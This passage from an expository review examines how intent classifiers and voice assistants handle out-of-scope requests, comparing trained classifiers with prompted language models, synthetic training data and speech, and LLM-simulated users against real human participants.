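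These accuracies are far below the 96% on CLINC150, but the difference does not measure the loss from laboratory to field. The classifiers were not tested on further sentences by the same experts, so their accuracy on laboratory data is unknown. They also had an average of only 8 to 21 training sentences per intent, compared with 100 in CLINC150. Qi and colleagues found that BERT reached 83.8% on CLINC150 with five examples per intent and 94.7% with 30. Scarce training data could therefore explain a loss of several points, and perhaps more than ten for the gaming site. BERT's accuracy there was 58.5%, so a large part of the gap would still need another explanation.

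One of those causes is that annotators often disagreed about labels because some intents overlapped, such as a general intent for offers and a specific one for a 100-night trial offer. Experts settled the disagreements, but a classifier trained on a few sentences per intent can hardly be expected to match their decisions. Some of its errors are therefore labels that one of the annotators would have chosen too.

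The annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, because the training sentences were all in English. The out-of-scope shares therefore probably include some customers who wanted something the chatbot offered. Because people typed the messages, the test sets contain misspellings, which a spoken system would not receive, but no background noise or misheard words.

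The best accuracies on all messages, both in scope and out of scope, were in the low 70s for all three chatbots. For the gaming site, a program that declined every message would do about as well, scoring 72%.

Arora and colleagues removed training sentences that meant nearly the same as another sentence for the same intent, and accuracy fell clearly for two of the three chatbots. The mattress shop lost 45% of its sentences, and BERT's in-scope accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.1%. The gaming site also lost 45%, and accuracy fell from 58.5% to 53.0%. The supplement shop lost 31%, and accuracy fell by only about a point. The researchers conclude that the classifiers learn wordings rather than meanings. The supplement shop's result supports this less than the other two do, though that shop also started with the most sentences and lost the smallest share.

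### What a voice assistant declines

A study of a smartwatch assistant gives a view of rejection in a spoken system. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, examined six months of use by more than 500 German speakers, most of them aged 60 to 90. The assistant's confidence fell below its threshold for 6% to 7% of requests. The researchers removed duplicates and replies given in the middle of a dialogue, then labelled the 3,030 utterances that remained:

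| What the assistant had declined | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant, such as conversation or television | 70.6% |
| Requests that it supports | 24.1% |
| Requests that it does not support | 3.4% |
| Unclear requests | 1.9% |

The threshold caused the assistant to decline seven supported requests for every unsupported one. In some of the supported requests, the recogniser had garbled the important word, writing "Pultmessen" when the user wanted the watch to measure a pulse ("Puls messen"). If that ratio holds for everything the assistant declined, it wrongly refused about 1.5% of all requests. A wrong refusal could be serious for a user trying to call for help.

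Unsupported requests may have been much more common than the 3.4% figure, because the study covers only what the assistant declined. An unsupported request that contained a familiar phrase could have passed the threshold and received a wrong answer instead of being declined. The large share of overheard speech matches the school sessions in the Kid Space study, where most of the classifier's errors came from conversations between people. The labels are partly guesswork, since the researchers had only transcripts and could not ask the users what they meant.

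Schneider and colleagues then tested ways of separating speech meant for the assistant from the rest. Small classifiers trained on the labelled utterances were about 91% accurate. Gemma 4, a language model with about four billion parameters, reached 89% when the prompt included a few examples. Qwen 3.5, a model of similar size, reached only 45% because it classified almost everything as meant for the assistant. A general language model is therefore not necessarily good at rejecting speech that isn't meant for the assistant.

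### A trained classifier against a prompted language model

Larger language models can do much better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They trained RoBERTa on labelled sentences, including 250 out-of-scope ones. They also trained a simple classifier that relies on which words and word pairs occur in the sentence. Claude's prompt listed the intents and allowed the answer "out-of-scope", but contained no example sentences.

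| Test | RoBERTa | Word-based classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, in-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 36.4% | 85.6% |
| CLINC150, all test sentences | 89.1% | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| ATIS, accuracy | 95.9% | 95.2% | 84.1% |

Claude caught far more of the unplanned requests than RoBERTa but made more mistakes on the planned ones. The published F1 scores imply that Claude declined about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope sentences and gave another 330 or so the wrong intent, while RoBERTa declined only about 11 and mislabelled about 170. So roughly a third of Claude's in-scope errors came from declining too readily, and the rest came from confusing one intent with another.

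On ATIS, the collection of flight requests, Claude scored nearly 12 points below RoBERTa and 11 below even the word-based classifier. Some ATIS labels are combinations such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often chose a sensible combination that was not the official one. The trained classifiers had seen thousands of sentences labelled by these conventions. Rodrigues and Vas expect a few examples in the prompt would narrow the gap.

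The researchers also tested recognition errors. They had a speech synthesiser read out 120 CLINC150 sentences, added white noise, and transcribed the result with a small version of Whisper. Without noise, Claude labelled 98.3% correctly and the word-based classifier 92.5%. With noise as powerful as the speech, the word error rate reached 28.9%, and accuracy fell to 92.5% for Claude and 80.0% for the word-based classifier. The experiment left out RoBERTa, so it does not show that a prompted model copes with noise better than a good trained classifier. The sample is also small, and the drops amount to 7 sentences for Claude and 15 for the word-based classifier.

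A final experiment split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained only on the first app's intents, scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because it could not output labels it had not been trained on. Claude, given the list of intents for whichever app was in use, scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second. If designers discover a common unplanned request, they can support it in a prompted model by adding a line to the list, whereas a trained classifier needs labelled sentences and retraining.

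Claude was also much slower, with a median response time of 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. One in twenty requests to Claude took about 1.8 seconds or longer. In a spoken conversation, this delay adds to the time needed for speech recognition and synthesis.

Rodrigues and Vas work on a commercial voice platform where every customer has its own list of intents. They recommend a prompted model for that situation, which suits the product, but they also published the ATIS result, which goes against that advice. They tested only one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones exist, so their figures don't establish a limit for prompted models.

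### How the share of unplanned requests changes the ranking

On all of CLINC150, the two models were practically tied, at 89.1% and 88.5%. That result depends on the make-up of the test set. If a share $s$ of utterances is out-of-scope, the general accuracy formula from the theory section becomes

$$A(s) = (1-s)\,a + s\,r$$

where $a$ is in-scope accuracy and $r$ is out-of-scope recall. With the published values, the two models' overall accuracy would be:

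| Out-of-scope share | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.1% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 46%, as in Kid Space's Planting game at the school | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| 72%, as on the gaming site | 68.7% | 86.6% |

The two systems are equally accurate overall when the share of out-of-scope requests is $s = 6.8/(6.8+27.5)$, or just under 20%. At that share, RoBERTa's 6.8-point lead on planned requests balances its 27.5-point deficit on out-of-scope ones. The CLINC150 test set is close to this point, with 18% of its sentences out of scope. With half as many, RoBERTa would have been clearly more accurate overall.

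A team that tests on its own laboratory data, with perhaps 5% unplanned requests, would choose RoBERTa because it scores 5 points higher than the other model. If 46% of real users' requests are unplanned, RoBERTa scores 9 points lower, even if the planned requests are unchanged.

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but some are worse than others. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* measures out-of-scope recall because a missed out-of-scope request produces a completely wrong reply, whereas a needless refusal only makes the user try again. If a developer doesn't count needless refusals as errors, RoBERTa's error rate is 3.8% on planned requests and 41.9% on unplanned ones, while Claude's is 7.3% and 14.4%. The break-even share of unplanned requests then drops from 20% to about 11%. It would be higher for a developer whose users find refusals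 especially annoying.

RoBERTa's weakness can also be partly corrected. Only 1.6% of its training sentences were out-of-scope, so it learned to give that class a low probability. The correction for a new intent mix described in the theory section would multiply the odds of "out-of-scope" by about 13 for a test set like CLINC150's, and by about 50 if 46% of requests were out-of-scope. This would raise out-of-scope recall but lower in-scope accuracy somewhat, and it could move the break-even point considerably. However, the correction assumes that unplanned requests in real use resemble the 250 in the training data, which is a strong assumption because the class includes everything else a user might say.

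Claude's recall may not carry over to real users either. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven language models on HINT3, giving each one relevant examples in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, detected 74% of the out-of-scope messages to the mattress shop, 72% to the supplement shop and 56% to the gaming site. In a separate controlled test, language models became worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as the researchers added intents or made them broader, and their performance fell more than that of a small trained classifier. A model can plausibly assign almost any complaint to a broad intent such as "problem with my account".

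### Teaching a classifier where its knowledge ends

Since developers cannot collect every kind of unplanned request, some recent methods manufacture them. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, use two pretrained sentence encoders. One is general, and the other has had extra training on unlabelled text from the system's domain. A small network combines their outputs and learns the known intents plus an out-of-scope label. For that label, each round of training uses about 500 general-knowledge questions and 500 artificial points, which the researchers make by mixing the representations of two sentences with different intents:

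$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta\,h_1 + (1-\theta)\,h_2$$

Here $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A point halfway between "check my balance" and "report a lost card" resembles both intents but belongs to neither. The network therefore learns to assign low confidence in the gaps between intents, where unplanned requests that resemble known intents are likely to fall. Finally, DROID rejects any utterance whose most probable intent scores below 0.7.

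The researchers left some of CLINC150's intents out of training and treated them as unknown in the test, along with the dataset's own out-of-scope sentences. DA-ADB, an earlier method that learns a boundary around each intent, was one of the strongest methods they compared.

| Share of intents known | DROID, known | DROID, unknown | DA-ADB, known | DA-ADB, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.0 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 93.2 |
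| 50% | 93.8 | 96.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |
| 75% | 93.2 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 86.0 |

The figures are F1 scores, and the score for known intents is an average across those intents. The score for unknown requests depends on how common they are in the test. With 25% of the intents known, 4,560 of the 5,700 test sentences are unknown, so a program that declined every request would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 89. With 75% known, the same program would score about 58. DROID's 92.5 with 75% known is therefore more impressive than its 98.6 with 25% known.

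*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes a classifier that represents each intent by two clusters of training sentences and rejects any request that falls outside all the clusters. The F1 score for unknown requests fell for every method they compared as the share of known intents rose, which they attribute to greater overlap in meaning. Overlap probably plays a part, but the scores would tend to fall anyway as unknown requests become rarer.

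DROID's good results depend heavily on an encoder that received extra training. On a banking dataset with 25% of the intents known, replacing this encoder with a general one reduced the F1 score from 90.8 to 65.6 for known intents and from 95.6 to 89.8 for unknown requests. The extra training used text from CLINC150, which also supplied 1,200 of the out-of-scope test sentences. If the training text included those sentences, even without labels, the scores are somewhat too high. All the tests used single written sentences in English.

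Scores are lower on real messages than on laboratory data. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier for easy utterances and sent uncertain ones to a language model with eight billion parameters. The language model picked one of the three most likely intents or rejected all three. They trained it to reject intents without using any out-of-scope sentences, by pairing ordinary training sentences with three wrong intents. On HINT3, a dataset of real user messages, the system caught 74% to 84% of out-of-scope messages, and its in-scope accuracy was between 56% and 83%.

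Zaera and colleagues also tested the method on 6,492 utterances from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When the language model made every final decision, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%, but precision stayed at 51%, so about half of the utterances the system declined were requests it could have handled.

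## Training sentences and test users produced by language models

Before launch, developers who lack real users can use language models to generate training sentences and simulate test users, but both have many of the faults of laboratory data. In one study, a speech recogniser trained on synthetic children's voices had a word error rate of 2.1% on other synthetic speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. In another, a customer service agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

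### Asking a model for sentences

The simplest prompt names an intent and asks for examples. In *Large Language Model Data Generation for Enhanced Intent Recognition in German Speech*, Pekarek Rosin, Kaplan and Wermter (2025) asked for ten voice commands that an older person might give a home assistant to raise the shutters. The prompt also asked for varied wording, specified how to mark the start and end of each command, and told the model to print nothing else. They repeated such prompts for six intents, collected about 2,500 sentences from each of three language models, and then removed ungrammatical and irrelevant ones by hand.

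The label "no command", for speech that the assistant should ignore, needed the most work because the models kept producing real commands for it. The researchers added examples to the prompt, such as "My son helped me with the garden yesterday" (in German). Nearly all of their examples mention help, lights or shutters, because the researchers wanted to prevent false alarms. Overheard conversation and television, which made up most of what the German smartwatch assistant declined, would seldom resemble these examples.

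Repeating one prompt thousands of times also produces repetitive sentences. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, therefore vary the prompt. Their method, developed with the travel company Booking.com, starts from a written definition of each intent:

1. A language model proposes plausible sequences of intents for a conversation.
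2. For each intent, a program adds details such as the destination, and a writing style such as short keywords, slang or an aggressive tone.
3. The model writes one to five exchanges about that intent.
4. A second model labels every user turn, and the program discards turns whose label differs from the intended one.

The last step removed 7% of the turns generated for a public dataset and 9% of those generated for a real trip-planning assistant. Classifiers trained on the remaining turns were 93.3% and 90.7% as accurate as those trained on human-annotated data. For example, if human-annotated data gave 90% accuracy, the generated data would give about 84% and 82%.

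Varying the style helped more than varying the topic. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that varied style stops the classifier from linking an intent with a style that happens to accompany it in the training data. For example, if a language model wrote every complaint politely, the classifier might mislabel a rude one.

They also tried correcting the style after generation. They had a language model rewrite real users' messages in its own style, then trained another model to reverse the change. Applying this second model to plain generated sentences improved the results by 4.7%, less than asking for different styles from the start. The method also requires real conversations, which a new product does not have. Zhang and Yu's terse rewrites, produced from instructions alone, had lowered accuracy.

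### Three generators tested on each other

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Llama 3 and LeoLM, a smaller model built for German. Most of their test speech came from a speech synthesiser, which read out the generated sentences in voices modelled on four people in their seventies. The real recordings came from 30 German speakers aged 50 to 99, who spoke 52 set sentences. The table gives the accuracy of DistilBERT, the classifier that did best on the real recordings.

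| Source of training sentences | Synthetic speech, ChatGPT's sentences | Synthetic speech, LeoLM's sentences | Synthetic speech, Llama 3's sentences | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 87.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| LeoLM | 74.3% | 86.7% | 67.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 71.5% |
| All three | 94.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 72.3% |

Every classifier trained on sentences from a single language model scored about 87% on that model's sentences and 67% to 75% on sentences from the other models. Sentences evidently differ in style from one language model to another, as they do between design teams, so testing a classifier only on sentences from the model that produced its training data doesn't reveal this drop in accuracy.

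Training on the combined set gave by far the best results on synthetic speech, but on real recordings it did almost 11 points worse than training on LeoLM's sentences alone. The combined set had an unfair advantage in the synthetic tests because it contained sentences from every generator used in those tests. A developer with no real recordings to test on would therefore have chosen the combined set over LeoLM's sentences.

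The other two classifiers also scored higher on the real recordings when trained on LeoLM's sentences rather than ChatGPT's, by 8 and 10 points. A generator's fit to the users' language may therefore matter more than its size, though the evidence is limited to three classifiers and one set of recordings.

Speech recognition errors do not explain the lower scores on real speech. The researchers had adapted their recogniser to the real recordings, and its word error rate was 5.7% on them, compared with 10% to 15% on the synthetic speech. Most of the remaining difference must come from the wording, or from where the researchers drew the line between a command and "no command".

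A classifier trained on the real recordings reached 95.1% accuracy on them, 12 points more than the 83% reached by the best classifier trained on generated text. But the recordings contain only 52 different sentences, so the first classifier's training data probably included every test sentence. It scored only 35% to 38% on the synthetic speech. If each sentence occurs equally often, one sentence makes up about 2% of the test, so the 12 points could come from six or seven sentences. The speakers did not choose their own words, so even the 83% may not hold for people using the assistant at home.

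### Sentences that drift to another intent

A prompt that names only one intent gives the language model no information about similar intents. A model asked for sentences about where a bank card is accepted might write "Can I use my card in Norway?", which could equally belong to an intent about supported countries. Training on such sentences makes it harder for the classifier to distinguish the two intents.

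Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, look for these sentences with a sentence encoder $f$. For each intent $y$, they average the encoder's lists of numbers for its $n$ human-written examples:

$$c_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(u_i^{(y)}\right)$$

They count a generated sentence as ambiguous if the nearest average belongs to an intent other than the one in the prompt. They then either drop the sentence or ask the model for another, this time also naming the intent to avoid. If the new sentence is ambiguous too, they try again, up to three times.

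By this measure, more than 40% of the sentences that the model Mistral 7B wrote for a hospital reception robot were ambiguous, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote for a banking dataset and CLINC150. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 score of a BERT classifier trained on five human examples per intent plus generated ones, with one of the three encoders the researchers tried.

| Treatment of ambiguous sentences | Banking, 77 intents | CLINC150, 150 intents | Hospital robot, 8 intents |
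|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 71.1 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| Drop them | 70.5 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Replace them, up to three attempts | 71.6 | 85.3 | 77.3 |

Dropping the ambiguous sentences raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the robot's dataset, which has a few broad, overlapping intents, but lowered it on the other two datasets. One likely reason is that the detector wrongly flags some sentences. The average of five sentences represents an intent only roughly, so a correct but unusual sentence can lie closer to another intent's average. Dropping such sentences removes variety and leaves some intents with fewer examples. Replacing sentences keeps the number of examples equal across intents, which may be why it didn't lower accuracy, but it gained half a point or less on the two datasets with more intents.

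Filters of this kind, like the Kid Space team's paraphrase filter, tend to keep sentences that resemble a developer's existing examples. They make the training data cleaner but don't add wordings the team hadn't thought of.

### Synthetic children's voices

Developers can also synthesise speech to train the recogniser, whose errors caused most of the lost accuracy in Kid Space. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) copied the voices of 80 children aged 7 to 12, using one clip of each child telling a story from pictures. The clips were usually about four seconds long. A synthesiser then read out 200 sentences in each voice, and the researchers used these 16,000 recordings to train the small version of Whisper further.

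| Further training | Word error rate, real children | Word error rate, synthetic children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Synthetic speech | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Real speech | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Both | 9.2% | 1.9% |

Training the recogniser on synthetic speech removed nearly three quarters of its errors on synthetic test speech and worked better there than training on real speech. On speech from real children, it removed about a sixth of the errors and left almost twice as many as training on real speech did. Adding synthetic speech to the real training recordings did not clearly help with these children's speech.

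The synthetic speech was cleaner than children's speech partly because Goodarzi and colleagues deleted words such as "um" and "uh" from the texts to keep the synthesiser from reading out scripted hesitations. The cloned voices also differed from real children's in rhythm and articulation. Clear pronunciations of "five" do little to train a recogniser for a child whose "five" sounds like "bye".

The wording of the training sentences mattered more than the voices reading them. Training on story sentences read by children's voices from another collection gave an error rate of 17.7% on the real storytellers, close to the 16.4% with the storytellers' own voices. Training on sentences from science lessons, read by the storytellers' voices, gave an error rate of 24.5%, which was worse than with no further training. Reading the design team's sentences aloud in hundreds of voices would therefore probably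 not make up for unrealistic wording.

Synthetic speech can still reduce the amount of real speech a developer needs. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) reports that training on synthetic speech plus 25% of the real recordings matched training on all of them. The method added simulated room echo to the synthetic speech and changed how the recogniser combined its internal layers. Neither study measured intent accuracy, and a recogniser can improve on average while mishearing the short words that decide an intent.

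### Simulated customers and 451 people

A language model can play the customer while an agent tries to help, as in *τ-Voice*. The standard test bed for typed conversations is τ-bench, which contains customer service requests for a shop and an airline. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 165 tasks with 31 simulators and with 451 paid adults, who played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

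Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did, by up to 14 points. GPT-4o's turns show some of the differences:

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give every detail at once. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". People were more likely to blame the agent when it made a mistake, while simulators often politely offered another piece of information.

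Short turns matter most for an intent classifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier labels 95% of longer turns correctly but only 70% of short ones. Its accuracy would be 94.8% on GPT-4o's turns, of which 1% are short, and 87.8% on people's turns, of which 29% are short. The larger share of short turns would by itself lower accuracy by 7 percentage points after launch.

To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues compared each habit's rate among people, $H$, with its rate for the simulator, $M$:

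$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o scores about 48 out of 100 for politeness, calculated as 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3). The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index that combines such scores with task success and user ratings, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger language models were not reliably better at playing customers, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful and clear.

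Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings moved some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent also appeared to perform worse with four models built to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to poor role-playing rather than realism, and one of the models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

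The success rates depend on an automatic check of the shop's or airline's database. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check was the same for people and simulators, so the comparison is still informative, but the 63.6% success rate does not measure how many customers would have been satisfied.

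The participants in this study were paid role-players, not real customers. On Pittsburgh's bus information phone line, recruited callers completed more calls than the public did. If the role-players in this study were also easier to serve than real customers, a simulator overstates performance by more than the study could measure.

### Errors in both directions

Simulators don't always make an agent look better. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks according to how often GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, completed them in five attempts. They took three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Participants in four countries then did the tasks with the same agent, with about 40 people in most groups.

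Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had a 60% success rate in simulation. Part of the first difference may come from how the researchers picked the tasks. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level would probably have succeeded if the simulation had been run again. The lower success rate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, but it could be due to chance, since there were only three tasks at each level.

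Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average absolute difference between people and the simulator across levels, weighting each level by its number of human conversations.

| Participants | Success with people | Average mismatch, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
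| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator's average over the six levels is set to 50% by design. The overall result for speakers of Standard American English, 50.6%, looks almost perfect because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulator overstated success by about 11 points. The gap between the two American groups was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant.

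The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two companies using different simulators could report results about 9 points apart for the same agent.

The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never find out that it should ask more questions.

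### Simulators trained on real conversations

Training a simulator on real users' messages may correct the tidiness of prompted simulators, but the result depends on which users' messages are used. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained one simulator on each of seven collections of chatbot conversations. Each simulator had to present the same 100 mathematics problems to the same assistant, revealing each problem over several short turns. The assistant solved 9.6% of the problems with one simulator and 26.8% with another.

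The choice of collection could also change how assistants compared. With one simulator, a larger and a smaller assistant were nearly tied, at 9.6% and 10.0%. With another, the larger one led 24.8% to 14.4%.

The easiest of the seven collections to recognise came from crowd workers following instructions. A classifier that saw only the user's messages identified the source of 86% of these conversations, compared with 53% across all seven collections. The simulator trained on these conversations was also the worst at predicting what users would write in each of the other collections. A simulator can therefore pick up crowd workers' habits from its training data, and a developer who tests with it is in effect still testing on laboratory data.

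### From typed chat to speech

All of these comparisons between people and simulators used typed messages. The simulators' politeness and habit of giving every detail at once would carry over to a telephone test in which a synthesiser reads their text aloud, since the words stay the same. The mismatch between dialects could grow, because typing shows only vocabulary, grammar and spelling, while speech adds pronunciation. The sizes of the gaps between people and simulators do not carry over, because people speak differently from how they type and a voice system also has to handle misheard words and interruptions.

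A text simulator with a synthesiser attached cannot interrupt the agent, because it receives the agent's reply only when the reply is complete. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can. While the agent is talking, one part of the model repeatedly decides whether to keep listening, interrupt or take its turn. Another part then writes what the simulated user will say, including marks for emotion and hesitation, and a third turns this script into speech.

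The researchers built the training data from existing dialogues, mostly written ones. They split phone numbers and email addresses over several turns, and added interruptions, emotions and disfluencies such as "book it for Monday, Tuesday". This produced 1,034 hours of speech. The simulator learned to give its details gradually, at about the pace of people in recorded conversations, whereas general speech models gave most of them in the first few turns even when prompted not to.

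These habits made the agent's task much harder. The table gives an F1 score for the details that an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had recorded by the end of the conversation.

| Simulated user | Agent reads the exact text | Agent reads the recogniser's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general speech model | 86.8 | 83.1 |
| SpokenUS | 73.8 | 49.5 |

Recognition errors lowered scores by 3.7 points with the general model and by 24.3 points with SpokenUS. The agent often accepted a misheard detail instead of asking the user to confirm it, especially after the user had hesitated. These scores cover details such as times and names. An intent classifier would probably lose less accuracy, as it did when researchers added fillers to written requests.

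Lee and colleagues did not run the same test with human callers, so nobody knows whether 49.5 or 83.1 is closer to the score with real users. They chose how often the simulated user would interrupt and hesitate, considered a quarter of its turns for interruptions, and added no background noise. Listeners rated SpokenUS's conversations higher than recordings of people, at 4.06 to 3.67 out of five, so a simulator can apparently sound convincing without behaving as people do.

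### When a simulator is worth using

Developers usually use generated data because real data is expensive to collect. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues point out that developers would have to record people again for every new function, whereas training a classifier on the study's generated sentences took a minute or two. A company entering a new country, one of the cases Abbasiantaeb and colleagues describe, may have no local conversations to use. Synthetic speech also lets a developer avoid storing customers' voices, although cloning a voice still requires a recording of someone.

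Simulation can cover events that are too rare or too dangerous to record. The German study asked its language models for one- or two-word calls for help, because a person in an emergency may not manage a full sentence. Few developers could collect real examples of such calls before launch. They can use generated calls to find out that a classifier fails on them, but not to measure how often it would succeed with a frightened person lying far from the microphone.

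Repeatability helps most when developers compare two versions of the same system. They can test both versions overnight with the same thousand simulated users, which would be impossible with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to check that the ranking stays the same. In the German study, the 52 real sentences were enough to overturn the ranking from the synthetic tests.
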